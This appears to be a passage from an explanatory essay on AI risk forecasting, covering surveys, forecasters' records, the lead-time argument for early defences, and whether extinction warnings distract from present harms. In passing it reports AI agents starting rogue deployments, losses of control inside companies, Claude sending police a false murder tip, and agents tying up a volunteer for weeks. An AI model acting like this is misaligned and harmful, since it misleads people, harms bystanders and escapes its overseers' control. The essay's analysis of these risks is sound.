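The researchers who were asked about occupations had first given dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. That probably made them think of everything a job involves, including the parts nobody lists. Those who were asked about tasks may have imagined something more like a series of tests. Each researcher answered only one of the two questions, so none had to reconcile the two dates. The form of the question had a smaller effect. People gave later dates when asked to estimate the probability for a given year than when asked to name the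 year for a given probability.

Estimates of the danger also depended on wording. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among researchers who answered a question about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Someone could quote the survey accurately to make the danger seem remote, using 2116 and 5%, or alarming, using 2047 and 10%.

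A similar split appears in *The AI expectations gap*, an October 2026 survey by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) that did not cover AI researchers in general. Among US adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expected the discovery, and just over half expected AI to be able to do that much of their own work. Both groups may be right to consider the discovery more likely, since making one discovery is a different achievement from doing most of an ordinary job. Anthropic's staff see the newest models before most people do, but they also chose to work at a company founded on the belief that AI will be very powerful.

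The newest survey of researchers asked about policy, and more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026). This shows that worry has spread well beyond a few campaigners. The result doesn't show when researchers expect trouble, since someone could want a slowdown because of a small chance of disaster in 2040.

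Researchers' forecasts of AI capabilities also go out of date quickly. In the next survey of the same series, from December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI solved one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast. Alpöge settled another in November by proving the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

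### Forecasters' records

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts and includes both the 2054 date and the September solution. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

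Some forecasts for 2026 were much too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that the best AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year. The best score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

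*AI 2027* did unusually well as a forecast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By July they put it at about 75%, which would leave the real world about four months behind the scenario after 15 months. Their November update puts the real world five months ahead, but it is based on a different measure, how much AI speeds up AI research.

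Todd suggests a correction for company leaders' forecasts. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that what they predicted in six months would take six to 18 months. If the same correction applies to Amodei's botnet forecast, his 6 to 12 months becomes 6 to 36, or March 2027 to September 2029. That is still soon, but a rule based on forecasts of product capabilities may not apply to hacking swarms.

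The review also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none so far. At the end of 2025, AI's share of work tasks was 5.7%, a little higher than the expected 4%. So forecasters badly underestimated what AI could do but were roughly right about how slowly it would change the economy, which broadly fits the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*.

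None of this shows who is right about loss of control. Two forecasters could both correctly give a 90% chance that AI will be able to do some dangerous thing by 2028, but disagree about how likely people would then be to lose control. If one says 50% and the other says 2%, their overall forecasts are 45% and 1.8%, and their excellent records on capabilities support both equally. People who underestimated AI have good reason to expect capabilities sooner, and if they already thought capable AI would be hard to control, they should expect loss of control sooner too. But someone who thinks control is easy can accept all of Todd's corrections without becoming much more worried.

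Forecasts of a takeover are also very hard to score. Suppose someone considers a 10% and a 1% chance of takeover over the next year equally plausible. A year without a takeover has a 90% chance under the first forecast and a 99% chance under the second, so after such a year the person should favour the lower figure by only about 52 to 48. A 50% forecast over three years is easier to test, but Christiano made his conditional on development at full speed, so a slowdown would leave it untested. If a takeover did happen, few people would be able to score the forecasts afterwards.

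Forecasts of smaller losses of control are easier to check. METR judged in the spring that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, and the Hugging Face attack came close to being one that summer. The attack supports METR's judgement about incidents of that size, but only weakly, because it is a single case.

### Whether a distant danger can wait

Some people who think loss of control is distant conclude that nobody needs to worry yet. The usual reply is the lead-time argument, which holds that people have to start building defences early enough to finish them before control is lost.

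Nobody knows when humans might lose control of AI, so the practical question is how likely the defences are to be late. The table compares a near forecast with a distant one, assuming in each case that the yearly chance of losing control, if it hasn't already happened, stays constant.

| Median forecast | Time needed for defences | Chance of being late if work starts now | Chance if work starts in five years |
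|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 21% | 75% |
| 3 years | 8 years | 84% | 95% |
| 30 years | 1 year | 2% | 13% |
| 30 years | 8 years | 17% | 26% |

For defences that take eight years, waiting five years adds 11 percentage points to the chance of being late under the near forecast and 9 points under the distant one. Someone who expects the event in 30 years has almost as much reason to start now as someone who expects it in three, because under the near forecast slow defences would probably be too late even if work started now. Delaying quick defences is reckless if the event is probably three years away, but does much less harm if it is probably 30 years away.

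The assumption of a steady yearly chance matters a lot, and it doesn't fit every forecast. With Lee's median of 50 years, it would imply a 24% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. Lee gives less than 10%, because he thinks robots have to improve first. On his figures, people could wait 12 years to start an eight-year project and still have less than a 10% chance of being late. So the lead-time argument doesn't prove that everyone should prepare for everything now. Someone who shares Lee's view could reasonably postpone defences that matter only once AI can do without people. But losses of control inside AI companies have already begun, so his view gives no reason to postpone defences against them.

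If the near forecasts are right, there may be too little time to prepare. Christiano thinks that security at the leading companies is too weak to stop thieves from taking a powerful model or the methods for building it, and that governance may not be mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect securing such systems to take years, so if superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving within one year, starting today may not be enough. People would have to find defences that take less time to build, or delay superintelligence. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He would rather they paused now, because he expects that slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would mean giving up a great deal.

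### Early measures aimed at the wrong problem

Preparation can also start too early to be useful. Researchers who designed defences in 2015 could not have known that leading models would write out their reasoning in ordinary language. By 2025 many researchers considered reading that text one of the best ways to monitor AI, and by late 2026 it was becoming less useful. A large programme begun in 2015 might have spent ten years building tools for a different kind of AI.

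Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. For example, governments might restrict advanced AI to a few trusted companies to keep it from spreading. That would concentrate power in those companies and leave fewer people able to find their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather reduce uncertainty and make society resilient enough to absorb and recover from many kinds of attacks or accidents.

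This is a good objection to drastic measures such as Christiano's pause. Advocates of a pause accept a large and certain loss because they think the alternative is worse, so whether to pause depends on how likely they are to be right. The objection is weaker against milder measures that would be useful on either view. Kapoor and colleagues want regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, which would also give Christiano earlier warning of an intelligence explosion. Better security would protect companies from ordinary thieves as well as from rogue agents, and incident reports would help investigators whatever caused the incident.

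### Whether distant risks distract from present ones

Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as reproducing racial bias in hiring or spreading false information. Attention is limited, and predictions of extinction make headlines more easily than biased hiring does.

Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. In every group, people worried much more about immediate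 harms than about existential ones.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that one worry displaces another in people's minds, but much weaker evidence about institutions, whose time and money are limited. A parliamentary committee that spends the autumn on superintelligence has less time for hiring software, and a foundation can't use the same grant money for both. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas critics complain about years of coverage.

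Prominent warnings influence what leaders talk about. In May 2023, hundreds of experts signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Less than two weeks later, according to Fisher and Severini, the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a set of measures on AI and presented them as a response to the statement. To show that such warnings also distract from present harms, someone would have to find work on those harms that governments or funders dropped as a result.

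Present and distant harms have also become harder to separate. When Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and when OpenAI's agents kept a volunteer busy deleting pages for three weeks, the harm was small and immediate. A rule requiring companies to find and report such incidents within days would have helped the people affected, and would also give earlier warning of larger incidents.
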